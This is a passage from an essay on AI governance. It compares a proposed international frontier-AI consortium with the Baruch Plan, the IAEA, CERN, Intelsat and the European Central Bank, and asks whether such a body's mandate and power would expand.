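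Baruch did not specify who would carry out the punishments, and the Authority still had no soldiers. But the threat of punishment would now have backed its decisions. An applicant who was refused a licence and went ahead anyway could have been treated as a criminal. And since Baruch thought that only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from safe work, the Authority would in practice have decided much of what counted as a crime.

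In the same speech, Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, so that it could add to its legal powers "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". Forethought warns of something similar in an AI project, but Baruch was recommending it. He was already enlarging the mandate as he introduced it, since he hoped that the guarantee would also protect against biological weapons and gas, and "perhaps - why not! - against war itself".

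### The Soviet objections

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a much simpler treaty. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons first and added controls later, whereas the Americans wanted controls first.

Gromyko gave his reasons in a speech on 14 February 1947, printed in the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He complained that the United States would go on making bombs, and using them to pressure others, until everyone had accepted its plan. He had a point, since Acheson's committee had stressed that nothing in the plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Gromyko agreed that violators should be punished, but only by the Security Council with the veto intact, as the UN Charter required. He accepted majority votes for the routine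 work of control and inspection.

By March he was attacking the Authority itself. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, describes a speech in which he predicted that a majority on the control body would be hostile to the Soviet Union and refused to let that body decide the fate of the Soviet economy. He also said that under international management, countries would end up splitting the profits according to their shares. That was a caricature of the American plan, but it comes close to describing MacAskill's draft, in which countries buy equity and vote according to it.

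It is hard to know how much of this was sincere. According to the introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, so a softer veto clause might well have changed nothing. Still, whether or not Stalin was sincere, a government that expects to lose every vote has a good reason to stay out of a body that can punish it.

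### World government for one subject

Some of the people involved, including the plan's main designer, Oppenheimer, saw it as a step towards world government. In Baratta's account, Oppenheimer told Baruch that preventing war required international law that applied to individual citizens, as American federal law does, and called for a "world government in the field of atomic energy". He did not want to scrap the UN Charter or found a world state, but he wrote that a commitment made in one field could be extended to others.

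Oppenheimer also had a theory of how the authority would outgrow its mandate by carrying it out well, and he favoured that outcome. He thought an authority that only forbade things would never earn anyone's loyalty, so it needed useful work and a staff who took pride in it. He doubted that the United States would have a federal government at all if its functions had not mattered to the people.

Acheson was contemptuous of the idea when Baruch's team discussed it with him in May 1946. He replied that the only ways to go further than the consultants were a treaty binding every country to fight a violator, which would mean little, and world government, which would not mean a "damned thing". He later explained that no government works when a fifth of the people refuse to go along with it. Gromyko, by contrast, feared that such a government would work and would serve the Americans.

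### From monopoly to sanctions

The reasoning that led from the consultants' design to Baruch's can apply to any development monopoly. An exclusive right has no effect if others can ignore it, so somebody must enforce it. Enforcement requires finding violators, which requires access to places the monopolist does not own. Detection deters violators only if they expect to be punished. If violators can veto the punishment, it exempts the strongest states, which are the most likely to succeed in breaking the monopoly.

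Each step is reasonable, but the argument shows only that somebody must hold these powers, not that the developer must. The consultants kept some of them separate from the Authority. They suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might have to make its case to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to let the Authority in. They also wanted a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority. In MacAskill's draft, by contrast, the organisation itself rules on whether a country is in good standing, and therefore on its trade.

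Separating the powers helps less than it seems to, because judges and diplomats would have depended for the facts on the Authority, which was designed to know more than anyone else.

### The agency that governments founded

The UN talks produced no agreement. Congress had already put American atomic work under a national body, the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest international agency, to which governments would give nuclear material for peaceful use. It became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute came into force in July 1957.

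The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It does not own the world's mines, enrichment plants or reactors, although it has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. Its board takes most decisions by majority vote. The board can suspend help to a state that breaks the rules and report that state to the Security Council, where permanent members can still veto sanctions, roughly as Gromyko had asked.

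The record of inspection without ownership is mixed. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. The consultants had feared this kind of evasion. Baruch's worry about enforcement also came true: the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which is hard to reconcile with the consultants' view that inspection offered no prospect of security while states ran their own plants. The IAEA, which had no monopoly to protect, has also not become anything like a government.

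### Does the argument hold for AI?

The obvious counterpart to uranium in AI is computing power. It is scarce and physical, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a group of governments could control the supply at least as easily as the consultants hoped to control ore.

The "red light" is harder to reproduce for AI. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so a ban on private mining would have done little economic harm. AI chips are already used throughout the economy, and the same data centre can run a bank's software one week and train a forbidden model the next. A consortium could send inspectors to check how people use the chips, but policing the use of a lawful thing is the task the consultants thought hopeless. Or it could own the chips and lease them out. It would then control much of the world's computing, a far bigger economic role than providing half of the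 atomic power supply.

Theft is a harder problem for software than for reactors, because a thief can copy model weights unnoticed and run them the same day, whereas seizing a reactor is a public act that would have left other countries months to respond. The consultants' main safeguard was to spread the assets among members, but doing this with model weights would give thieves more places to steal from. MacAskill suggests splitting the weights between the founders, which protects against theft by a member but gives up the balance the consultants wanted, in which every region would have had a working plant if the system collapsed.

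No sanction can retrieve a leaked model either. The consortium could still limit thieves' access to chips, which would restrict how widely they could use the model and make it harder to train a better one. Apart from that, it could protect its lead only by building something more capable before the copy spread. That would make it much harder to pause, and the ability to pause was MacAskill's main reason for having a monopoly.

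## CERN and Intelsat, two charters that stayed narrow

Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, which was never created, CERN and Intelsat became working organisations, and AI proposals copy them most often. CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, has kept to physics since 1954. Intelsat held close to a monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade and later became an ordinary company. Neither ever governed anyone, so mandates do not always grow. Whether that is reassuring about AI depends on why these two stayed narrow.

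### What CERN may do

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) is best known for two rules. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

A less famous clause, which probably matters as much, limits CERN to a short list of activities: building and running laboratories for research on high-energy particles, and organising international cooperation in nuclear research. The convention also specifies the first machines and their energies. A new programme that fits the list needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states. Adding to the list requires an amendment that every member must accept in writing. In December 1967, CERN's council proposed an amendment to allow a second laboratory with a much larger accelerator, and it took effect in January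 1971.

Each CERN member state has one vote, although richer members pay more. A state can join some programmes and stay out of others, and it can leave CERN at the end of the financial year after it gives notice.

### How the rules have held up

The physicist John Ellis, who spent much of his career at CERN, believes that it has always applied its rule against military work strictly. In his contribution to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), he describes a CERN director-general's visit to a possible partner, which ended early when the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. CERN dropped another institute after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some of its partners do both civilian and military research, but a fence separates the two groups and CERN works only with the civilians. The paper defends such rules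 and Ellis is sympathetic to them, but his examples are specific. He also admits that CERN can hardly check what each of its 12,000 or so visiting researchers does elsewhere.

The rule restricts what CERN does, but not how others use the knowledge it produces. Any army can read CERN's papers, like anyone else. That has been tolerable because nobody has found much military use for them.

Having the rule in a treaty also helps. DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, has a similar commitment in its guiding principles. In June 2024, while the European Commission and the German research ministry were pressing for closer ties between civilian and military research, DESY's directors opened a discussion on whether to keep the commitment. CERN's managers could start the same discussion, but they could not drop the rule unless every member state agreed.

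CERN's worst recent strain came from the war in Ukraine. At the end of 2023 its council decided not to renew agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they ran out in 2024, though it kept a restricted link with an international institute at Dubna, in Russia. CERN had not excluded a country's scientists in this way even during the Cold War, and the UN Security Council had required its one earlier exclusion, of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993. Altmann and colleagues think the ban harmed science and may push the excluded researchers towards military work.

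Member governments made this political decision in the council, but it was not mission creep, because CERN ended up doing less than before. It shows that governments can use exclusion from a narrow organisation as a sanction, and how much that hurts depends on what the organisation supplies. Losing access to CERN hurts a country's physicists, while a country that lost its good standing under MacAskill's draft treaty would lose its AI-related trade.

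Work with companies has caused less trouble. CERN runs joint computing projects with technology firms, and it patents and licenses some of its inventions. Patents are published, so patenting meets the letter of CERN's duty to publish, though a licence can still give one firm rights that others lack. The convention bars the director-general from accepting gifts whose conditions conflict with CERN's purposes.

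### Intelsat and the shrinking American share

Intelsat was a Cold War project. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. Fourteen states, counting the Vatican, signed interim agreements on 20 August 1964, and Comsat managed the system on their behalf.

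Votes followed each member's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. That gave the United States just over 60%, and a limit on new members' votes guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches. In practice, according to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously.

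The allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Talks on a permanent treaty began in 1969, the year the satellites first covered the whole world, and the resulting agreement, INTELSAT (1971), entered into force in February 1973. Comsat stopped managing the system after a transition. Votes on the board of governors still depended on use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could therefore block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

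After that, the American share fell as other countries used the system more. By 1996, the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put Comsat's stake at 19%, still the largest of any member. MacAskill's draft, by contrast, would fix the American share at 52%.

### The duty to consult

The hardest argument in the talks was over the United States' demand that members promise not to set up or use any other satellites for international public traffic. A group of countries led by France refused. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz 1986), they thought Intelsat gave too few contracts to firms outside the United States, and they feared losing control of their own communications.

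The compromise was a duty to consult. A member planning its own international satellites first had to show Intelsat that they would not interfere with its signals or do it "significant economic harm". The assembly, where each state had one vote, then had six months to give its findings. These were only recommendations, and Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the United States and the firms seeking licences all agreed they were not legally binding.

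By the mid-1980s Intelsat had examined six separate systems and found that none would cause significant harm. Twenty-two countries had proposed a European network, the Arab League had proposed its own, and Algeria wanted to use Intersputnik, the small Soviet rival. Intelsat's board often reasoned that the traffic would not have gone through its satellites anyway.

The United States, which had argued hardest for a single system, abandoned it on 28 November 1984, when President Reagan determined that separate international systems were in the national interest. US regulators began to authorise them in July 1985, provided they stayed off the public telephone network. PanAmSat, the first private competitor with global ambitions, began launching satellites in 1988. Others followed within a decade, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic, as Hecker (2005) told a congressional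 committee in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*.

These competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. They also pointed out that many of its owners were state telephone companies that decided whether competing satellite firms could enter their national markets. This was the closest Intelsat came to public power, and its owners held that power, not Intelsat. Intelsat's managers complained instead that decisions among governments took too long.

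GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes how Congress in March 2000 pressed Intelsat to privatise by making its American licences depend on it. Intelsat had already announced that it would privatise, and its members, eventually 148 countries, formally decided to do so in November 2000. Intelsat was profitable, with net income that year of $504 million on revenue of $1.1 billion, according to SpaceNews. On 18 July 2001 it moved nearly all its assets into a company in Bermuda and gave its owners shares. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005.

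Governments kept a small treaty body, ITSO, which no longer had any satellites, to check that the company continued to serve poor and remote countries. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) lists training and other help for members that was "not necessarily specified in the ITSO Agreement". This was some mission creep. Training courses are harmless, but they suggest that a narrow charter alone does not stop an organisation from looking for more to do.

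### Little to threaten anyone with

CERN's and Intelsat's mandates may have stayed narrow partly because neither organisation had much to threaten anyone with. CERN has to publish its results, so it cannot withhold them. Intelsat had more leverage, because a poor country without an undersea cable had few other ways to reach the world. But the treaty required it to charge every user the same rate for the same service, and it could serve countries that were not members. Cutting a country off would also have cost money for the telephone companies at the other end of each call, and those companies owned Intelsat. These are only two cases, and AI researchers picked them as models from among successful organisations, so we can't infer from them how often mandates stay narrow.

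CERN never had anything to withhold, but a monopoly AI consortium that kept its model weights secret would. Forethought expects AGI to matter for intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drones and military research, and the consortium could refuse access to one country while serving the rest. A duty to publish the weights would remove that power by letting anyone run the model, including armies and terrorists. Keeping dangerous systems away from them is a large part of the case for a monopoly, so the consortium would have a reason to keep the weights secret.

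### Members could go elsewhere

CERN never had a monopoly. Its convention requires it to avoid duplicating the work of national laboratories, and the United States ran competing accelerators for decades. Intelsat began with a monopoly. Its treaty still referred to a single global system, but gave it a right to be consulted rather than a continued monopoly.

That right was weak, and I think the weakness did more than anything else to keep Intelsat out of politics. 

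A government that disliked Intelsat's prices or contracts could build its own system after a six-month review, so it had little reason to fight over who controlled the organization. Intelsat also faced competition from cables, which its treaty did not cover.

A monopoly on frontier AI deliberately removes this safeguard. Under MacAskill's draft, rivals would need a permit, and the organisation would set the threshold for requiring one. It could therefore extend its control to competitors' new methods, whereas Intelsat could not extend its control to undersea cables.

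### A satellite can only relay signals

The best explanation for why CERN stayed narrow is that its capability is not general. "High energy" is a moving standard, much as "frontier" is. The smaller of the two accelerators in the 1953 convention reached 0.6 gigaelectronvolts, and each beam of CERN's present machine, the Large Hadron Collider, reaches 6,800. But an accelerator with 11,000 times the energy still only collides particles. It does not make CERN any better at running a health service or planning a war, so no government asks it to do either. A more capable AI model can do kinds of work that its predecessor could not, so an organisation that owned such models would become useful to more ministries with every release.

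CERN did once produce a general-purpose technology, the World Wide Web, and in 1993 it put the software in the public domain. That precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because CERN had not spent billions on the web and nobody at the time thought it was dangerous to release.

In *CERN for AI*, a proposal for the European Union, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues call for a public laboratory because they expect advanced AI to become the most important general-purpose technology of our time. They argue that Europe cannot leave such a technology to foreign companies or rely on regulation alone, and that a public laboratory would bring it under democratic oversight. They would spend €30–35 billion over three years, roughly eight times CERN's budget, whereas the European Future AI Initiative has started with little more than €1 billion.

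This is a reasonable argument for governments to build AI, but it does not explain what would keep the laboratory to research. The proposal also drops most of what made CERN's charter narrow. It calls for openness where responsible and security where necessary, instead of a duty to publish. It also calls for private co-funding and for benefits to be shared among the participating governments and businesses. Juijn and colleagues hope the AI will help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on military work. The main protection against mission creep is competition, because they want Europe to catch up with American companies, not replace them.

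### Armies had their own satellites

Governments also kept their security work away from both organisations. CERN's members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Intelsat's treaty did not apply to satellites that a state used solely for national security, and the Pentagon had its own. The Pentagon was also Intelsat's largest American customer, but it bought ordinary capacity and kept its most sensitive traffic on its own network. Intelsat never had to make decisions about war because armies did not depend on it for their most important communications.

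A monopoly consortium could not copy this arrangement. If its treaty exempted national-security AI, every large state would build frontier models under the exemption, ending the monopoly. Without the exemption, the consortium would be the only lawful source of the best military AI. Defence ministries would have to ask it for help, and its council would have to decide whom to help and against whom. A charter could forbid all military use, but each member would then need assurance that the other members, and every state outside, were keeping to the ban. The consortium would be the obvious body to verify this.

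### Forethought's case for Intelsat

Forethought's case rests on Intelsat's success as well as on the parallel between two commercial technologies. Intelsat sold a service, paid its investors and gave its members access to the technology. It was also built quickly. Governments signed the interim agreements two years after Congress passed the founding law, and the satellites covered the world five years later. The United States could have built the system alone, but it gained from sharing because the system needed other countries to accept ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

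Joint control also changed the technology. The telephone company AT&T had planned medium-altitude satellites that would mostly have linked rich countries. The American government pushed Intelsat towards satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which worked with cheaper ground stations and could serve poor countries too. Forethought suggests that an AI consortium could similarly steer AI towards safe and beneficial uses.

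Forethought does not claim that an international AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly the best model for one. It accepts that AGI would have far more military importance than satellites did, and suggests limiting full membership to a few close allies, perhaps the Five Eyes countries. This would make the project easier to found, but it would also exclude most of the world from an organisation that, unlike Intelsat, would be impossible for outsiders to compete with.

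The interim agreement is the part of the Intelsat model that transfers least well to an AI consortium. In 1964 the United States took control of the early decisions and accepted that it would have less say later. Its allies could accept the wait because they expected to catch up, and by 1969 they were in a stronger position to bargain. The interim arrangements lasted until 1973. If an AI consortium went through an intelligence explosion during a similar period, the members with the most votes at the start could hold a decisive capability before the second round of talks began, and they would have little reason to give up their share of the votes. Forethought notes a milder version of the problem, that the United States may be less willing to accept a smaller say later if it expects its dominance to grow.

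## The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

The European Central Bank (ECB) is probably the closest existing parallel to a monopoly AI consortium. CERN and Intelsat kept to their narrow missions partly because they had little leverage and their members could go elsewhere. The ECB also has a narrow charter, but it controls the supply of euros, which its members need and cannot get from anyone else. When several of them ran into financial trouble after 2009, ECB officials pressed elected governments on pensions, wages, dismissal rules and budgets.

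### One goal and one tool

The ECB has run monetary policy for the countries that use the euro since 1999. The EU treaties make price stability its primary goal, which in practice means inflation of about 2% a year. It may also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where that does not endanger price stability. The treaties forbid governments to give it instructions, because politicians facing an election may want interest rates that are too low to keep prices stable. The treaties also forbid the ECB to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them.

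An AI consortium would have a similar design if its charter confined it to developing frontier AI and shielded its engineers from political pressure. Like the ECB, it would also have a tool that nobody else had. When the ECB lends to a commercial bank or buys a bond, it creates the euros by crediting an account, so it cannot run out of them. Too much new money can cause inflation, but the ECB has no fixed limit on how much it can create. Governments that adopted the euro gave up the power to create their own money, much as members of a monopoly consortium would give up the right to build the best AI.

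In the crisis the ECB used this power to lend to banks and to buy government bonds. Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so even a sound bank runs out of cash if enough customers want their money at once. Central banks therefore lend to banks in trouble against collateral, meaning assets they keep if the loan goes bad. In the euro area, a bank that has run out of the collateral the ECB accepts can ask its national central bank for Emergency Liquidity Assistance (ELA), a loan against weaker collateral. The national central bank bears any loss. But the ECB's Governing Council, made up of the national governors and the ECB's six board members, can stop the lending, which during a bank run amounts to the power to close a country's banks.

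Governments borrow by selling bonds, which are promises to repay a fixed sum with interest, and they sell new bonds to repay the old. If investors doubt that a government can repay, they demand higher interest, which makes repayment harder. A central bank can interrupt this by buying bonds from the investors who hold them. The purchases raise the bonds' price and lower the interest rate that new lenders demand, so the government can go on borrowing. The ECB may do this because the treaty ban on buying government bonds covers only purchases directly from governments, though the government benefits either way.

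The ECB (2010) announced its first such purchases on 10 May 2010, days after euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to rescue Greece. It said that some bond markets were working so badly that its interest-rate decisions no longer affected the economy properly, and it noted that governments had promised to cut their deficits. By the end of 2012 it held bonds with a face value of €218 billion, according to the ECB's *Details on securities holdings acquired under the Securities Markets Programme* (2013). Italy had issued €102.8 billion of them, Spain €44.3 billion, and Greece, Portugal and Ireland the rest.

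### The letter to Ireland

Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers, and in September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed nearly all the banks' debts. When the guarantee ran out two years later, the banks could no longer borrow from investors and turned to the central banks instead. By November 2010 they owed the central banks about €140 billion, or 85% of Ireland's annual output. The ECB's *Irish letters* (2014) reports that this was about a quarter of everything the ECB had lent, though Ireland held less than 1% of the ECB's capital.

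The economist Karl Whelan, of University College Dublin, concludes that the ECB told the Irish government on 12 November that it had to apply for a rescue. His evidence, in Whelan (2015), *The ECB and Financial Assistance Programmes*, includes statements by the finance minister, his adviser and the governor of the Irish central bank. The government denied in public that it was in talks. A week later the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, put the message in writing. In his letter of 19 November, Trichet (2010) told the minister, Brian Lenihan, that the ECB would authorise further emergency lending only if the government made four written commitments:

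- to ask the other euro countries for financial support;
- to cut its deficit, carry out "structural reforms" and restructure the banks, in agreement with the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB;
- to put new capital into the banks, using the rescue loans and its own cash reserves;
- to guarantee repayment of the emergency loans.

He wanted a swift answer before the markets opened the following week. Ireland applied two days later, and the rescue came to €67.5 billion.

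A cautious lender might well ask for new capital and a guarantee, but the deficit and the reforms fall outside monetary policy. Trichet based his demands about them on the ECB's own legal limits. He reasoned that large emergency loans might breach the ban on financing governments, so the Governing Council had to consider attaching conditions, and that it also had to be sure the banks were solvent. Their solvency depended on the Irish state, so his letter also addressed the state's budget. The ECB thus used a rule meant to keep it out of public finance as a reason to ask for spending cuts. An AI consortium with a duty to prevent dangerous uses of its models could reason in the same way and end up with a say in how its customers ran their armies or laboratories.

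The ECB also insisted that Ireland repay in full the investors who had bought two failed banks' senior bonds, which are first in line for repayment. Both the Irish government and the IMF had wanted those investors to take losses. The published rescue programme did not mention the ECB's demand. Whelan cites an estimate that the demand cost taxpayers about €4 billion, a small part of the total cost, and he blames the government's 2008 guarantee far more. The ECB replied that EU leaders had ruled out such losses until mid-2013, and that imposing them would have endangered other banks.

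### The letter to Italy

By August 2011 investors wanted more than 6% interest to lend to Italy, whose debt was far too large for the existing rescue funds. On 5 August the ECB (2011) sent the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, a letter signed by Trichet and Mario Draghi, who was about to succeed Trichet. They asked for large-scale privatisation of local services, firm-level wage bargaining, a review of the rules on hiring and dismissal, stricter conditions for early pensions and a balanced budget in 2013, a year ahead of schedule. They also suggested that Italy might abolish its provinces and said a constitutional amendment on budgets would be appropriate. They wanted the government to enact most of this at once by decree and parliament to ratify it by the end of September.

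The letter does not mention buying bonds. Two days later, in a public statement, the ECB (2011) welcomed the reforms that Italy and Spain had just announced and said that "on the basis of the above assessments" it would actively carry out its bond purchases. The BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* notes that the ECB has always denied making the purchases depend on austerity. The wording of the statement makes that denial hard to believe. But neither side needed to spell out a bargain, because Berlusconi knew that the ECB could lower Italy's borrowing costs.

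The ECB did not get everything its letter asked for. Parliament passed a €60 billion austerity package in September, but the BBC reports that Italy adopted the pay and pension reforms only partly or not at all. By then the ECB had already begun buying Italian bonds, and stopping would have risked the collapse it was trying to prevent, so its threat was weaker than it looked. Berlusconi resigned in November. *The ECB's Role in Financial Assistance Programmes* (Whelan, 2012) describes it as widely agreed that the ECB's dealings with Italy led to his fall. That probably gives the ECB too much credit, since Berlusconi had also lost his majority in parliament.

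### The Troika, the promise of 2012 and the banks

From 2010 the ECB, the Commission and the IMF, together known as the Troika, negotiated rescue programmes and checked that governments were keeping to them. The IMF and the other euro countries put up the money, and the IMF had attached conditions to its loans for decades. The ECB lent the governments nothing, and its formal role was only to act "in liaison" with the Commission. Ajai Chopra, who led the IMF's team on Ireland, calls that description a myth in *The ECB's Role in the Design and Implementation of Crisis Country Programs* (2015). He worked alongside the ECB, but he was also party to the disagreements he describes. He recalls that the ECB wanted faster budget cuts than IMF or Commission staff did, and that its power to withdraw bank funding gave it enormous leverage.

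Whelan suggests a more mundane reason for the ECB's influence. The Commission did not seem to have enough qualified people to design and monitor a large programme, while the ECB had plenty of economists. If he is right, the ECB's role in setting Irish budgets grew at least partly because it had capable staff available, as an AI consortium presumably would.

The purchases of 2010 and 2011 had calmed markets only for a while. On 26 July 2012 Draghi, by then president, told investors in London that, within its mandate, the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". He also gave a legal argument (Draghi 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). He said that some governments were paying higher interest partly because investors feared their countries would leave the euro, and that if this fear kept monetary policy from working, removing it was the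 ECB's job.

The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the terms on 6 September. The ECB set no advance limit on its purchases. It would buy only the bonds of countries that had accepted a programme from the euro area's rescue fund, and would stop if they broke the programme's terms. The Governing Council kept full discretion over when to start and stop. Nearly three years later the ECB had bought no bonds under the scheme, yet Hinarejos (2015), a Cambridge legal scholar, credits the announcement with an important part in ending the acute phase of the crisis.

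In November 2014 the ECB took over supervision of about 120 of the euro area's largest banks, after EU governments voted unanimously to use a treaty clause written for that purpose. This greatly increased its power, but it was not mission creep, since the members debated the change openly and followed the charter. The change was also sensible, because national supervisors had missed or tolerated the problems in Ireland and elsewhere, and a lender of last resort ought to know whether its borrowers are sound. But the same organisation would now declare a country's banks solvent, decide whether to keep them operating, and help to negotiate with their government.

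### Why a sole supplier cannot stay neutral

The ECB played all three roles in Greece in 2015. A new government had rejected the terms of its rescue, and depositors were withdrawing their money from the banks. The ECB let emergency lending rise in small steps for months. At the end of June the government called a referendum on its creditors' latest offer, and on 28 June the ECB refused any further increase. Greece closed its banks and restricted withdrawals. The ECB raised the limit again on 16 July, after the Greek parliament had voted for the first measures of a new rescue.

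ECB officials said throughout that their rules left them no choice. Whelan calls this "simply untrue". As supervisor, the ECB had found the large Greek banks solvent in late 2014, and he thinks it could have promised to fund any solvent bank even if the government defaulted. The ECB's earlier conduct in Cyprus supports his view that the rules were flexible. According to Chopra, it approved emergency loans to two effectively insolvent banks there for about a year before changing its mind in March 2013.

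If the ECB had kept lending to the Greek banks, as Whelan wanted, the Greek government could have bargained, and perhaps defaulted on its debts to the other euro countries, without fear of losing its banks. Whelan says the threat to the banks was perhaps the creditors' key bargaining chip, and the ECB gave it to them by withholding the money. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, whom Chopra quotes, called the ECB "the Troika's enforcer". Had it kept lending, critics in Berlin would have accused it of financing the Greek government.

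This problem arises when only one organisation can supply something. Refusing then settles the outcome as surely as agreeing does, so the organisation's staff cannot stay out of a dispute by doing nothing. If several organisations could supply it, one could refuse without settling the outcome.

The ECB might still be impartial in the sense of following a rule that everyone accepted before knowing whom it would favour. Since the nineteenth century, central bankers have had a rule to lend freely to solvent banks, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. The ECB's rules took roughly this form, but they gave no clear answer in a crisis, because whether a bank was solvent depended partly on what the ECB did. An Irish bank was solvent if the Irish state could honour its promises, and the state could probably do so only if the ECB kept the banks open.

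An AI consortium would face harder decisions of this kind. If a country under cyberattack asked for the consortium's strongest model to defend itself, and its neighbour objected that the model could also be used for attacks, the consortium would be taking a side whether it agreed or refused. Its charter could promise help for "legitimate defence", but someone would still have to decide what counted.

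### Did the ECB overstep?

Whelan and Chopra both think the European Central Bank (ECB) went too far. Whelan says its statute lets it contribute to financial stability policies that other authorities pursue, but in the crisis it often made the key decisions itself and rarely had to answer for them. He finds it hard to imagine a US Federal Reserve official telling Texans that funding for their banks was a privilege, as an ECB official told the Irish. Chopra thinks the ECB's advice to governments was bad as well as outside its mandate. Ireland's economy was already flexible, so structural reform did little for a crisis that came from property and banks. Meanwhile, he argues, the ECB neglected its own job by raising interest rates in 2011, when unemployment was still rising, and later letting inflation fall well below its target.

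The ECB responds that it always acted within its remit. It blames Irish policymakers for weak bank supervision and poor public finances, and says they issued the 2008 guarantee without consulting their European partners. It argues that it could not lend without limit to banks that might be insolvent, so it had a duty to tell the government what would make further lending possible.

The critics concede much of this. Whelan agrees that the ECB's diagnosis of the Irish banks was right and that Ireland was heading for a rescue anyway. He also accepts that the EU had no common policy for failing banks, so the ECB in effect had to make one up. Chopra writes that an "institutional vacuum" gave the ECB power it had not been designed to hold.

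Necessity explains some of the ECB's actions much better than others. A central bank that has made a quarter of its loans to one small country's failing banks has to talk to that country's government, but the ECB did not need an opinion on Italian provinces to do its job. Yet even its less necessary demands arose because governments had left a gap, and the ECB could gain power without anyone there seeking it.

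### What the courts decided

Thousands of Germans, including the politician Peter Gauweiler, challenged the ECB's 2012 promise in Germany's constitutional court. They argued that the ECB was making economic policy, which belongs to member states, and indirectly financing governments. The German court was inclined to agree, but in 2014 it asked the EU's highest court for a ruling, which it had never done before.

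In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the ECB's promise to buy government bonds. The treaties do not define monetary policy, so the judges looked mainly at the purpose of the measure. They found that the purchases were meant to make interest-rate policy work across the whole euro area, which served price stability, and that they affected government finances only indirectly. On this reasoning, the same purchase can be economic policy when the rescue fund makes it and monetary policy when the ECB does.

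The judges also gave the ECB broad discretion on technical questions. They asked whether it had examined the facts carefully, given reasons and avoided a manifest error, but not whether it was right. They were stricter about the ban on financing governments. The ECB may not announce particular purchases in advance, and it must wait for some time after a government sells a bond before buying it. The conditions attached to the promise helped the ECB's case, because they kept governments from relying on the ECB instead of fixing their budgets. So the court, like Trichet in 2010, treated demands on a government's economic policy as a way for the ECB to stay within its limits.

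The Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón, had also argued that the ECB should stop monitoring the country's rescue programme as soon as it began any such purchases. Hinarejos notes that the judges did not mention the Troika.

The German court accepted the ruling in 2016. A later case, *Weiss*, concerned the much larger purchases that the ECB had begun in March 2015 to raise inflation. The Court of Justice approved these too, in December 2018, but on 5 May 2020 the German judges decided by seven votes to one not to follow it. According to the University of Milan's summary, they found the EU court's review of proportionality "not comprehensible" and therefore beyond that court's powers. Proportionality here means weighing the benefit for inflation against side effects on, for example, savers and public debt. The judges also faulted the German government and parliament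 for not challenging the ECB, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). They did not find that the ECB had financed governments.

Germany's Constitutional Court gave the ECB three months to justify its bond-buying programme. If the ECB failed, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to leave the programme, as PISM's *German Constitutional Court Undermines ECB Policy and Criticizes CJEU Judgment* explains. By the time of the ruling, the participating central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020).

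The confrontation ended after the ECB let the German authorities see documents on its deliberations and the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020. The purchases continued, and in 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its ruling further. Since its strategy review that year, the ECB has made proportionality a regular part of its decisions. It now has to explain itself better, but no court has ever stopped one of its purchase programmes.

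Other limits on the ECB have loosened. In July 2022 it announced a new scheme for buying the bonds of countries under market pressure, again without a preset limit. Unlike the earlier scheme, this one does not require a country to be in a rescue programme. The Governing Council decides whether the country's policies are sound enough, drawing on assessments by the Commission and others. The Troika's programmes ended when Greece left its last one in August 2018, but the treaty on the rescue fund still gives the ECB a role in any future programme.

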